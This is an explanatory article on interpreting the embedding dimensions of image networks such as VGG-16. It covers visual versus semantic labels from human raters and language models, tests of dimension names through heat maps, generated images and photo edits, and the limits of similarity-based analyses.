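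Text also contains some information about appearance, which complicates the sorting. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared how people and two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, represent 4,442 words. It found that both models were close to people on non-sensory properties but further away on sensory and motor ones. GPT-4, which had also learned from images, did better than GPT-3.5. A word embedding will therefore miss many visual properties, but recipes and gardening advice may be enough to link limes, lettuces and cucumbers through their colour. The embedding could then predict a "green" dimension well, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the dimension is semantic.

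The 162-network study allows a more complete check because it predicted loadings from image statistics as well as object names, so it covers both appearance and meaning. Mahner and colleagues represented the names with the language model BERT. They also made predictions from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of kinds, and from the first layer of an untrained ResNet-50. They then tested whether the dimensions that were predicted well were the ones raters had given a particular label. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen dimension with the label is predicted better than a randomly chosen one without it. Chance is 0.5.

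| Source of the prediction | AUC for "semantic" or "both" | AUC for "visual" or "both" |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.79 | about 0.5 |
| WordNet | 0.82 | about 0.5 |
| Image statistics | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Untrained ResNet-50 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Names and kinds predicted the semantic dimensions, and simple visual properties predicted the visual ones. Among dimensions that raters labeled purely semantic or purely visual, the difference between the two types of prediction separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.90.

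These results show that the distinction between visual and semantic dimensions isn't just one laboratory's convention, but they don't show that every label is right. An AUC of 0.79 means that about one in five pairwise comparisons is wrong. BERT and WordNet also provide only one description per object, so they can't explain why two photographs of a lime have different loadings.

### Objects that share a look

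The raters' task is hardest when objects of the same kind also look alike. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) calls all 66 dimensions of an existing human embedding "semantic", although the names it lists for them include "red", "white" and "circular or round". Other names combine a kind of object with an appearance, such as "wood-related or brown", "tools or elongated" and "paper-related or flat".

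As with wooden objects, raters could reasonably label a dimension of hammers and screwdrivers visual, semantic or mixed. The experts in the VGG-16 study labeled only a few of the human dimensions mixed. If they had also given that label to dimensions with names like "tools or elongated", the human embedding would have seemed less semantic.

Raters who see only the top images can also name a dimension too narrowly. If the 30 highest-loading photographs show dogs, a rater will probably write "dog", even if cats and horses have only slightly lower loadings. Showing photographs from lower percentiles, as Mahner and colleagues did for naming, reduces this problem.

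The grids in the 162-network study have the opposite problem. They contain at most one image per object, so that a single object can't fill the grid. If a dimension is high only for the twelve photographs of limes, its grid contains one lime and 63 other images with much lower loadings. A rater would probably choose "neither", although "lime" would be an accurate semantic name.

The online raters also worked quickly, with about 20 seconds for each of the 18 screens in a session of about six minutes. When the majority chose "both", dissenting raters split almost evenly between "semantic" (44%) and "visual" (42%). When the majority called a dimension visual, dissenting raters most often chose "neither" (43%), perhaps because a shared texture is easy to miss. Online raters may therefore underestimate the number of visual dimensions. Experts are more likely to notice a subtle texture, but they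 are also more likely to know what their colleagues expect to find, which could bias their ratings.

### Is the visual lean still there in newer networks?

In the 162-network study, most penultimate-layer dimensions were labelled "both" or "neither". The visual share was around 16% at every level of universality, so it was probably close to the semantic share of 19%. These ratings do not show that visual dimensions outnumber semantic ones.

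This is compatible with the VGG-16 study's finding that networks are more visual than people. The online raters did not sort any human dimensions, so there is no human share to compare with the 19%. The percentages are also shares of clusters, so if semantic dimensions form larger clusters, they will make up more than 19% of a typical network's dimensions.

Chen and Bonner examined more than 200,000 dimensions in networks with varied designs and found that the dimensions shared across networks include both simple image statistics and semantic properties. Their results make it unlikely that networks agree only on colours and textures, but they don't show which kind of property has more influence within a network.

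Some indirect evidence suggests that the visual lean persists. In November 2025, the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences' *When AI “thinks” like us* described current vision models' difficulties with objects that are related in meaning but look different, as one would expect if the models' similarities depend too much on appearance. The article presents AligNet, which further trains models on human similarity judgements, as a way to reduce the problem. Mahner and colleagues tested this training with nine networks but did not report whether the networks' dimensions also became more semantic.

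Multimodal language models might lean less towards appearance. In a study by Du and colleagues, summarised in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the dimensions fitted to two models' odd-one-out answers included both "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern". But an embedding of a model's answers can't show whether its image representation has become more semantic.

The 162-network study also provides little evidence about the newest networks, since its most recent ones include CLIP networks trained on collections such as DataComp and MetaCLIP, which date from 2023. The visual lean is well supported for the five networks that the experts rated, and plausible but not yet measured for networks from 2025 and 2026.

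A researcher could measure the balance between visual and semantic dimensions without recruiting new raters. For each dimension in a network, they could calculate how much better WordNet predicts its loadings than image statistics do, then average this difference across dimensions and repeat the procedure with a human embedding. Using the same photographs and number of dimensions for people and networks would make the comparison fairer than the current one. The result would still depend on the chosen image statistics, since simple measures of colour and edges can miss a complex shape.

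### Labels written by language models

Language models can produce far more labels than a few experts can. Mahner and colleagues had three multimodal models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, describe the 1,059 grids. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra then used these descriptions to give each dimension a semantic and a visual score between 0 and 1. A dimension counted as "both" if both average scores were above 0.5, and as "neither" if both were 0.5 or lower.

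The resulting labels matched the human majority for 52% of dimensions, close to the 55% average rate at which two groups of human raters chose the same majority label. The scores themselves agreed better with people. The semantic score correlated at 0.76 with the share of raters who chose "semantic" or "both", and the visual score at 0.54 with the share who chose "visual" or "both".

Much of the disagreement probably comes from turning scores into categories. One grid showed close-up photographs of prepared food, and eight of nine raters called it semantic. The models gave it a semantic score of 0.89 and a visual score of 0.49, so it also counted as semantic. A visual score of 0.51 would have changed the label to "both" and created a mismatch, although the descriptions would have been practically the same. The scores are therefore more useful than the labels for studying a visual lean.

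The models' visual scores were also higher for dimensions that recur in many networks (a correlation of 0.40), whereas predictions from image statistics showed no such relation. This may be because the models describe visual features common to objects of one kind, such as the green of plants or the white plates under food. They can mention these features whether or not they affect the loadings.

Language models, like people, can find a common property in images that share nothing of interest. All ten raters chose "neither" for a grid that showed animals, food, tools, vehicles and landscapes. Two of the models also reported no connection between the images, but GPT-5.6 Luna described many of them as having a single colourful subject with little background clutter. That is true of many photographs in THINGS, so it can't explain why these images have high loadings. Also giving the model a grid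 of images with low loadings on the same dimension would make such a description easier to reject.

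## Testing whether a name holds

A dimension's name implies predictions about images that nobody looked at when choosing the name. If a VGG-16 dimension is "green", a photograph of a green car should have a high loading on it, and repainting the car red should lower that loading. Mahner and colleagues ran several tests of this kind on VGG-16, and the results supported the names. They then compared the network's dimensions with human ones and found that some of the names were wrong.

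### Loadings for new images

The embedding has one row for each of the 24,102 original photographs and none for a new or edited image. To get loadings for other images, Mahner and colleagues used linear regression, which predicts the loading of image i on dimension f as

x̂ᵢ_f = w_f · zᵢ + b_f

Here zᵢ is the list of 4,096 penultimate-layer activations, w_f contains one weight per unit, and b_f is a constant. The weights and the constant minimise

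Σᵢ (xᵢ_f − x̂ᵢ_f)² + λ‖w_f‖²

where xᵢ_f is the loading in the embedding. The second term, called ℓ2 regularisation, keeps the weights small. Even with all the photographs there are only about six per weight, so without this term the regression could fit accidental details of these photographs and predict new ones badly.

The regression explained more than 75% of the variance in every dimension and more than 85% in most. At 75%, the typical error is 50% of the dimension's standard deviation, and at 85% it is 39%.

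A good fit is what we would expect from the way the dimensions were made. Let X be the table of loadings and Z the table of activations, and suppose that the loadings reproduced the dot products of the activations exactly, so that XXᵀ = ZZᵀ. If no column of X is a combination of the others, we can multiply both sides by X(XᵀX)⁻¹, which gives

X = Z [ZᵀX(XᵀX)⁻¹]

The matrix in brackets has one column of weights per dimension, so a linear regression could predict every loading perfectly. The real fit is imperfect because VICE fits choices instead of dot products, and 70 dimensions don't capture everything. This argument applies whatever the dimensions represent, so a high R² means that the regression is usable but doesn't support any particular name.

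For an edited photograph, the predicted change in a loading is w_f · (z_after − z_before). If this is not the change the name implies, either the name or the regression could be wrong. For example, if most of the green things in the original photographs are plants, the regression may put weight on units that respond to leaves. The predicted loading of a green car would then be too low, even if the dimension tracks green. A researcher could check this without the regression by simulating odd-one-out choices between the car and the original photographs, then fitting a row for the car while keeping the other rows fixed.

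### Heat maps

Grad-CAM is an established technique for finding the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. Researchers usually apply it to the score for a category, such as "dog". Mahner and colleagues applied it to the predicted loading on a dimension. In its standard form it has four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and record the activations of a convolutional layer, usually the last one. In VGG-16 this layer has 512 filters, with values at 14 by 14 positions.
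2. For each filter, calculate how much the loading would change if the filter's value at each position rose slightly, and average the results over all positions. This average is the filter's weight.
3. At each position, multiply the value of every filter by its weight, add up the products, and replace a negative total with zero.
4. Enlarge the resulting map to the size of the image.

Suppose there are only two filters, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. At a position where their values are 4 and 1, the total is 1.8, so the heat map is bright there. Where the values are 0 and 3, the total is −0.6, which becomes zero.

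Mahner and colleagues present heat maps for three dimensions, using photographs that include a torch and a wineglass. Different dimensions depended on different parts of the image, and these parts fitted the names people had given the dimensions.

A heat map shows where the relevant property is, but not what it is. The flame of a torch is fire, but it is also bright and orange, so a heat map that highlights the flame fits "fire", "bright" and "orange" equally well. Photographs in THINGS also have one object in the centre, so a highlighted patch there would seem to support almost any name for a kind of object. A photograph of a lime next to a lemon would be a better test of "green", because both are round citrus fruits and only the lime should be highlighted.

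### Images generated to maximise a dimension

Instead of highlighting parts of existing photographs, a researcher can search for new images with the highest possible loading. Mahner and colleagues used StyleGAN-XL, a generative network that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic image. They generated 100,000 images and predicted the loadings of each. For each dimension they selected the images with the highest predicted loadings, then adjusted the numbers behind these images in small steps to minimise

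−α x̂_f − β log p_f, where p_f = exp(x̂_f) / Σ_g exp(x̂_g)

and g runs over all the dimensions. The first part favours images with a high loading on dimension f. The second favours images whose loading on f is high compared with their loadings on the other dimensions. The constants α and β set the balance between the two.

For example, suppose there are three dimensions, both constants are 1, and we want an image for "round".

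| Image | "round" | "green" | "food" | p for "round" | Value to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green ball | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.60 | −2.49 |
| Grey ball | 2.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.87 | −2.66 |

The green ball has the higher loading on "round", but the grey ball has the lower total, so it is the better image. This criterion helps separate properties that usually occur together in photographs. If a dimension has high loadings for limes and lettuces, the search might produce a green object that is not a plant, or a plant that is not green, and either would help to choose the name.

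The search found images with high predicted loadings on the dimensions. When Mahner and colleagues put ten generated images next to the ten photographs with the highest loadings, the generated images seemed to have the properties the names describe.

The procedure was designed to produce high loadings, so they are not evidence for the names. The evidence is how well the images match the names, and someone who already knows a name can easily see a match. A stricter test would show new participants the images generated for one dimension along with ten possible names. If they picked the dimension's assigned name much more often than 10% of the time, the images would support it.

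The generator, StyleGAN-XL, also limits what can appear because it makes realistic pictures of familiar things. Even for a dimension that tracks something unfamiliar, such as a particular mixture of edges, it will produce pictures of things that people can name.

### What the most extreme images leave out

A feature visualisation is an image generated to activate part of a network as strongly as possible. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't trust your eyes* that such images are unreliable evidence about how a network processes ordinary photographs.

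Part of their argument is the mathematical point that we can infer little about a function's values elsewhere from knowing where it is highest and lowest. Suppose two units respond to the brightness of a patch, on a scale from 0 to 1. Unit A's activation equals the brightness. Unit B's activation stays at 0 until the brightness reaches 0.99, then rises steeply to 1. White gives both units their highest activation and black gives both their lowest, so their visualisations are the same. But for a light grey patch with a brightness of 0.8, unit A's activation is 0.8 and unit B's is 0.

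Geirhos and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose someone knows only a unit's highest and lowest activations and which images produce them. For neural networks in general, they cannot reliably predict whether the activation for a new image will be closer to the highest or the lowest value. This is true even if they know that the activation is a piecewise linear function of the image, as in a network that uses only ReLUs. Prediction becomes possible under much stronger assumptions, for example if the activation is known to change very slowly as the image changes.

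They also made visualisations deliberately misleading by adding a small circuit to Inception-V1, an image classifier. One unit then responded to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation showed a doughnut. The circuit contained a classifier that distinguished photographs from visualisations with 99.49% accuracy and switched the unit's behaviour accordingly. Manipulating every visualisation in the last layer this way lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

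Geirhos and colleagues also ran a test on an unmodified Inception-V1, which is more relevant because nobody has reason to think that VGG-16 contains such a circuit. In each layer, they compared the activations for a visualisation of a category with those for photographs of the same category. They scaled the results so that 1 was the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 was the similarity between photographs of different categories. The visualisations scored about 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, and the score rose only in the last third.

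Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not to confirm them. They contrast feature visualisation with heat-map methods such as Grad-CAM, whose reliability researchers understand relatively well.

The criticism applies only partly to the images in the VGG-16 study. The visualisations that failed the test started from random noise and looked clearly different from photographs. StyleGAN-XL's images are much more realistic, so VGG-16 may process them more like photographs. Running the same layer-by-layer comparison on the generated images and the photographs with the highest loadings could test this. The mathematical result also applies to someone who knows only the extremes, whereas Mahner and colleagues know the loadings of 24,102 photographs. A name for a dimension should therefore fit photographs with medium and low loadings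 as well as high ones.

### Edited photographs

If two properties always occur together in photographs, looking at more photographs won't separate them, but editing a photograph to change only one property can. Mahner and colleagues give examples in their supplement where they changed colour, object shape or background. The predicted loadings largely changed as expected, rising or falling on the dimensions that seemed to represent the edited property.

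Editing a photograph tests a dimension's name more directly than a heat map or a generated image does. If a researcher changes a white toilet in a photograph to black, it is still a toilet, so a lower loading on "white" is not due to a change in the kind of object. But a few examples can test only some of the 70 dimensions, and they don't show how often an edit fails to have the expected effect.

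A systematic test would also need control edits. Here are some invented loadings for the photograph of the toilet:

| Dimension | Original | Made black | Made a different shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| "white" | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| "black" | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| "bathroom" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The fall from 1.2 to 0.3 would mean little if every edit of that size lowered the loading on "white" by the same amount. The change of shape is a control, and ideally changes the activations as much overall as the change of colour does. In this example, the change of shape barely affects "white" and the change of colour barely affects "bathroom", so both names pass the test.

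The researcher should choose photographs at random from those with high loadings and add some with low loadings, because making a black chair white ought to raise its loading on "white". The expected changes should be written down before any edits are made. Testing all 70 dimensions with 20 photographs each, and two edits per photograph (one of the named property and one control), would take 2,800 edited images. That is too many to make by hand, but it would be practical with an image-editing model as long as people check a sample of the results.

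Semantic names are harder to test in this way because an object can be inedible and still look like food in a photograph. A perfect wax doughnut produces the same pixels as a real one, so VGG-16 has to give it the same loading on "food". For this network, the name can mean at most that an image looks like some kind of food.

A researcher can vary appearance and meaning separately to some extent. If a dimension represents food in general, its loading should stay high when the researcher replaces a doughnut with soup, rice or a whole fish, which look very different, but fall when the replacement is a swimming ring of the same shape and colour. If the loading is instead low for the soup and high for the swimming ring, "doughnut-shaped" would be a better name.

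### Comparing the dimensions with human ones

In a 2025 statement by the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way*, Mahner says of the heat maps, generated images and edits: "All of these strict tests indicated very interpretable dimensions." Problems appeared only when the researchers compared the network's dimensions with the human ones.

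Mahner and colleagues first compared the network and human embeddings as a whole. They calculated a similarity matrix from each, and the two matrices correlated at 0.55, so the network's similarities account for about 30% of the variance in the human ones. Noise in the human data probably explains little of the rest, since the human embedding captured about 91% of the variance that any model could explain.

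They then matched each human dimension to the network dimension that correlated most strongly with it, once allowing several human dimensions to match the same network dimension and once not. The best few pairs had correlations of up to 0.80, and the correlations declined gradually across the rest.

To test whether a few good matches produced the overall similarity, the network's dimensions were added one at a time, and the share of the human matrix they explained was measured at each step. It took 40 dimensions to reach 95%. This must be 95% of what the network's embedding can explain, or roughly 29% of the total variance, because the two matrices correlate at only 0.55. So more than half of the network's 70 dimensions contribute to its resemblance to people, and a few shared properties don't account for it.

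For pairs of dimensions that matched well, Mahner and colleagues looked for the photographs on which people and the network disagreed most. In one pair, both dimensions seemed to be about animals. But some animal photographs had high loadings on the human dimension and very low loadings on the network's. The network's dimension also had high loadings for things that are not animals, including natural objects, cages and mesh. In another pair, the human dimension contained string-like things, while the network's also contained objects unlike string. Mahner and colleagues suggest that the network's dimension may represent thin, curvy shapes or some specific property of the images.

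A dimension can match well and still contain this many errors. Suppose 200 of the 1,854 objects are animals, and the human dimension has a loading of 1 for each animal and 0 for everything else. Suppose the network's dimension has a loading of 1 for 164 of the animals and 36 other objects, and 0 for the rest. The two dimensions correlate at 0.80, as high as the best pair in the study, although on the network's dimension 18% of the animals have a loading of 0 and 18% of the objects with a loading of 1 are not animals.

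This also explains why the earlier tests missed the problem. Real loadings vary in size, so the 30 photographs with the highest loadings might all show animals even if many with slightly lower loadings do not. Generated images also represent only the very top of the range. A heat map of a dog shows that the dog matters in that photograph, but not that a wire fence would have a similar effect in another.

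Mahner and colleagues searched for the greatest disagreements, so the photographs show that errors exist but not how common they are. The Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences quotes Mahner as saying that "many" animals were missing and "many" other things included, without giving a number. A researcher could count the errors for a name like "animal" by checking the loadings against a list of which objects are animals, without any human similarity judgements. No such list exists for "string-like", so the human loadings are more useful there.

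Some of the missing animals may be in other network dimensions. If the human embedding has one dimension for animals and the network has one for mammals and another for birds, the human dimension will be paired with "mammals", and every bird will appear to be missing even though the network's embedding still separates animals from other things. To test this, a researcher could predict the human "animal" loadings from all 70 network dimensions, fitting on half of the objects and testing on the other half. If this works much better than predicting from the best single dimension, the embeddings differ partly in how they divide up the same information.

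Splitting doesn't explain why cages and mesh have high loadings. VGG-16 may have learned from many photographs of animals in cages, so that wire became part of what predicts an animal. Another possible explanation is that wire mesh and fur both have a fine, repeated texture. Photographs of empty cages and of animals in open fields would help distinguish these explanations, as would edits that remove the wire from in front of an animal.

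### Removing a dimension from a choice

A difference between two dimensions might not matter much if both lead to the same odd-one-out choices. To find out which dimensions a choice depends on, Mahner and colleagues deleted one dimension at a time from the embedding and recalculated the probability of the choice with the softmax rule used for fitting.

In the earlier example with the dimensions "round", "green" and "food", the lime has loadings of (1, 1, 1), the tennis ball (1, 1, 0) and the bread (0, 0, 1). The most likely choice is to pair the lime with the ball and leave out the bread.

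| Dimension removed | Lime · ball | Lime · bread | Ball · bread | Probability that bread is the odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| "round" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.42 |
| "green" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.42 |
| "food" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |

Deleting either "green" or "round" lowers the probability of the original choice from 0.67 to 0.42, because the lime then has as much in common with the bread as with the ball. Deleting "food" makes the original choice more likely, because "food" is the only dimension the lime and the bread share. The size of the change measures how relevant a dimension is to this choice, so "round" and "green" are equally relevant and "food" is less relevant.

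This test produced the earlier result that, across 10 million random triplets, semantic dimensions were most relevant for people, and visual and mixed dimensions were most relevant for VGG-16.

Mahner and colleagues also found that people and the network made the same choice in a sizeable fraction of triplets even though the relevant dimensions were very different. For example, given a lime, a lettuce and a brick, people might leave out the brick because the other two are food, while VGG-16 might leave it out because the other two are green. Agreement on choices is therefore weak evidence that two systems use the same properties. To tell which property a system uses, we need triplets in which the properties lead to different choices, such as a lime, a loaf of bread and a green bottle.

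With 10 million triplets, sampling error in these results is negligible. The labels are a bigger source of uncertainty because there are only 70 for the network. If one dimension is the most relevant in 5% of triplets, changing its label from "visual" to "mixed" reclassifies 5% of all the choices.

Deleting one dimension at a time also underestimates the importance of properties that are split across several columns. Suppose the embedding has two identical "green" columns, and the lime and the ball each have a loading of 0.71 on both. Together these columns contribute 1 to the dot product, as the single column did. But deleting only one lowers the probability from 0.67 to 0.55 instead of 0.42. "Round" would then count as the most relevant dimension, although the choice depends on greenness just as much as before. Deleting similar columns as a group would avoid this.

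The removal test measures how much a column matters, whatever the column is called. If the "green" column in the example represented smooth surfaces, deleting it would still lower the probability to 0.42. The result also applies only to the choices the embedding predicts. VGG-16's own similarities come from all 4,096 activations, and changing those requires intervening inside the network.

### When a name turns out to be wrong

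The cages and mesh show that "animal" is a poor name for the network's dimension, but they don't show that the dimension is an accident of the fitting procedure. A dimension can have good support even if every name proposed for it is wrong. It can recur when the embedding is refitted from other starting points, and removing it can change many predicted choices. In the 162-network study, Mahner and colleagues found that the least widely shared dimensions, most of which people could not interpret, contributed about as much to a network's similarities as the most widely shared ones.

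Whether people are the right standard depends on the researcher's aim. A dimension that puts cages with animals is a failure of VGG-16 as a model of human vision. If the aim is to describe VGG-16 itself, the dimension is a finding about the network, and the mistake was to describe it with a human category.

Agreement with people doesn't prove that a dimension's name is right. A network dimension could match the human "animal" dimension on all 1,854 photographs because it responds to fur, eyes and legs. It could then respond weakly to a new photograph of a jellyfish, or strongly to one of a fur coat.

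A failed name can suggest a better one. If the dimension that contains animals, cages and mesh tracks fine, repeated texture, then a wire basket and a hedgehog should have high loadings and a dolphin a low one. Digitally smoothing a dog's fur should lower its loading, even though the picture still shows a dog. If these predictions fail, texture is also the wrong name, and the researcher can return to the photographs to look for another.

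## What the embedding can miss about the network

Correctly naming a dimension doesn't show what the network does with the property. Suppose a dimension in VGG-16's embedding passes every test for "food". It helps to reproduce the similarities between images, and it is good evidence that the network encodes food, meaning that someone could tell from the activations whether an image shows food. But it doesn't show that the network uses this information to classify images, because the similarities don't depend on what the network does with the activations afterwards.

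### How similarity and use come apart

VGG-16's last layer calculates 1,000 category scores as weighted sums of 4,096 penultimate activations, so the activations can change in at least 3,096 independent directions without affecting any score. Variation in these directions still affects the similarities, so an embedding can contain columns that represent it.

An embedding can also miss a property that the network depends on. Suppose a penultimate layer has two units. Unit A is 0 or 10, unit B is 0 or 1, and the four combinations are equally common across images. The network outputs "yes" if B is 1, whatever the value of A. The median distance between images is 10, so a multiplier of 0.4 gives the RBF kernel a bandwidth of 4.

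| The two images differ in | Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Neither unit | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 0.97 |
| A only | 100 | 0.044 |
| Both units | 101 | 0.043 |

Two columns, one for each value of A, explain 99.95% of the variance in this matrix. The network encodes both properties, but the embedding contains only A, which has no effect on the output.

Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every network output unchanged, but makes the unit contribute 100 times as much to the squared distances between image representations. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses mathematically how representations can change while outputs stay the same in networks without ReLUs. It finds that comparing similarity matrices is a reliable way to compare what networks compute only if some constraint, such as keeping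 the weights small, ensures that each function has a single similarity matrix.

### An easy feature and a hard one

Ordinary training can have an effect similar to this artificial rescaling. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The networks learned both perfectly, including on new lists, and the last layer performed the same function for each feature.

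The researchers measured how strongly the penultimate layer represented each feature by predicting the layer's activations from the feature's value. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the results, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one only around 5%. In a plot of the first two principal components, the lists formed two clusters that differed only in the easy feature. When the researchers kept only these two components, the network still reported the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard one.

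The network nevertheless used both features. The researchers calculated the average difference in activations between lists with and without a feature, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. This reversed the network's answers about that feature, and only extremely large shifts also changed its answers about the other. Reversing the answers about the hard feature took a smaller shift.

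The imbalance can be even greater in a similarity matrix. If the similarities are dot products of centred activations and the features lie in orthogonal directions, a feature with a tenth of the variance contributes a hundredth as much to the sum of squared similarities. Suppose the easy feature has 50% of the variance, the hard one has 5%, and the remaining 45% is spread evenly over 30 other directions. The easy feature then accounts for 96% of the sum of squared similarities and the hard one for 1%, so representing the hard feature in the embedding reduces the squared error very little.

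Lampinen and colleagues did not fit a non-negative embedding. A narrow RBF kernel might do somewhat better than principal components because it emphasises close neighbours. t-SNE also emphasises close neighbours, and it showed the hard feature more clearly when there was only one easy feature. When the network had to learn more easy features, the hard one was again difficult to find.

### Why some features take up more variance

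One cause is that the networks learned the easy feature first, and its variance kept growing while they learned the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance but did not close it.

The other main cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in more ways than an easy one. To tell whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, it can check for "at least one" and "both", or for "only the first" and "only the second". These intermediate results produce different patterns of activation, and the variance is divided among them. When Lampinen and colleagues counted all the patterns that the relevant inputs could produce, and also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared.

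Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the networks' outputs were perfectly accurate for both.

The feature that an image network represents most strongly depends on its architecture. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to output the colour, texture and shape of objects in synthetic images. Convolutional networks without residual connections (shortcuts that carry activations past some layers) represented colour most strongly. ResNets, which have these connections, represented shape most strongly, although they also learned colour first. Both biases were weaker in the penultimate layer than in the pooling layer before it.

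VGG-16 has no residual connections, so its visual dimensions may be prominent partly because colour accounts for a lot of variance, whether or not the network relies on it heavily. This can't fully explain the lean towards visual dimensions, because ResNet-50, which has residual connections, shows it too.

### Misleading comparisons between networks

A network trained on both an easy and a hard feature had similarities much like those of a network trained only on the easy feature, and very different from those of a network trained only on the hard feature. In some cases, networks trained on the same hard features were less similar to each other than to networks trained on easier features. Results were similar with cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance.

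The same bias could affect the universality scores in the 162-network study. A dimension may recur because many networks represent it strongly, whether or not they all depend on it. Ease of computation is unlikely to be the main reason for this strength, since the most universal dimensions mostly describe kinds of objects, which are hard to identify from pixels. Frequency in the training data is a more plausible contributor, because many of the networks were trained on large numbers of photographs of common objects.

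A property that does not recur across networks can still matter a great deal to one of them. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) compared pairs of image networks and found that some concepts learned by only one network in a pair were very important to that network's decisions.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) partly defends these comparisons. It agrees that variation irrelevant to the task can dominate a similarity matrix and make networks that compute the same function look unrelated. But it argues that networks trained on hard tasks share a core of task-relevant structure, which researchers can recover by correcting for the irrelevant variation.

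For the penultimate layer of a classifier, a simple correction is to fit the embedding to the category scores, which removes all variation that the last layer ignores. Some evidence suggests that this changes the similarities in a useful way. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found that, for networks trained with the standard classification objective, the category scores consistently predicted human odd-one-out choices better than the penultimate activations did.

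### Encrypted calculations

In the small networks, the hard feature was weak but still easy to read once someone knew where to look. Lampinen and colleagues show that a system can use information without representing it in any readable form. Their example is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

A very simple version of homomorphic encryption adds a secret number to each value. To add 3 and 5, we could encrypt them as 715 and 293 by adding 712 and 288. The computer adds the encrypted values to get 1,008, and someone who knows the secret numbers subtracts their sum, 1,000, to get 8. Inspecting the computer's memory would reveal neither 3 nor 5, although the result depends on both. Fully homomorphic encryption also allows multiplication, and so any calculation built from addition and multiplication.

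Lampinen and colleagues note that calculations on encrypted data are too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason why networks tend towards simpler representations. They don't suggest that trained networks encrypt their activations. The encryption example is also less relevant to the penultimate layer than to earlier ones, because the category scores must be computable from the penultimate layer's activations with a weighted sum.

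### Features in a large image network

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, looked for similar patterns in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. They used non-negative factorisation to find 10,000 directions in its 2,048-unit penultimate layer, ten for each category. Replacing the layer's activations with reconstructions from these directions left more than 99% of the network's predictions unchanged.

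A feature counted as simple if a linear regression could already predict it from early layers, and as complex if the regression could do so only from layers near the end of the network. The simple features included sky, grass, lines and watermarks. Ears, whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex. A feature's importance was measured as the average size of its contribution to the category score.

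Complex features tended to be less important than simple ones at the end of training, but not after the first pass through the data. This is partly reassuring, because a method that favours simple features will often find ones that matter. However, progressively removing the most complex features noticeably reduced the network's performance. Fel and colleagues call them "support features", which are important together even though each one matters little. An embedding with 50 columns could omit most of them, and testing them one at a time would make the loss seem small.

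Variance is a poor guide to usefulness in other networks too. *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis* (2023) trained new classifiers on the activations of a residual network. In the later half of the network, the components needed for 90% of the classification accuracy held only 20 to 40% of the variance. Components with low variance also contained information that improved one type of classifier. Because the classifiers were not part of the network, these results concern what the activations encode. Shi and colleagues review tests of behaviour that support the same conclusion, including one in which changing a component with less variance had a larger effect than changing one with more.

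### Overlapping and nested features

Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot recover features stored in superposition. For example, suppose a layer with two units has to represent three properties. It could give them directions 120 degrees apart, with (1, 0) for "food", (−0.5, 0.87) for "round" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "green". A doughnut is round food, so its activations are the sum of the "food" and "round" directions, (0.5, 0.87). Bread is only food, a grey ball is only round, and a green bottle is only green.

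| Pair | Shared property | Dot product if properties simply add up | Actual dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doughnut and bread | "food" | 1 | 0.5 |
| Doughnut and ball | "round" | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bread and ball | None | 0 | −0.5 |
| Doughnut and bottle | None | 0 | −1 |

The similarities are no longer sums of contributions from shared properties, so non-negative columns for "food", "round" and "green" cannot reproduce them. A fitting procedure might instead choose columns for combinations of these properties. The features overlap much less in a layer with thousands of units, but there may also be many more of them. Sparse autoencoders are better suited to this problem.

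An embedding can also miss properties nested within broader ones, particularly if it was fitted to odd-one-out choices. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) notes that choices between random objects mostly reflect broad categories. If 200 of the 1,854 THINGS objects are animals and 30 of those are birds, about one triplet in 31 contains at least two animals, but only one in 1,330 contains at least two birds. The choices therefore reveal far more about "animal" than about "bird", and even less about what distinguishes an owl from a parrot. Factorising the similarity matrix directly includes every pair of birds, but it may still split "bird" and "animal" into columns that nobody would choose.

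### Shared structure across thousands of dimensions

VGG-16's embedding leaves about 16% of the variance in the similarities unexplained. This remainder may be more than random detail peculiar to the network, which would have no counterpart in a human brain. Some evidence for this comes from a different network, ResNet50. In *High-dimensional alignment of neural networks and visual cortex*, Shen, Conwell and Bonner (2024) compared its activations with brain scans of eight people, each of whom had seen 10,000 photographs.

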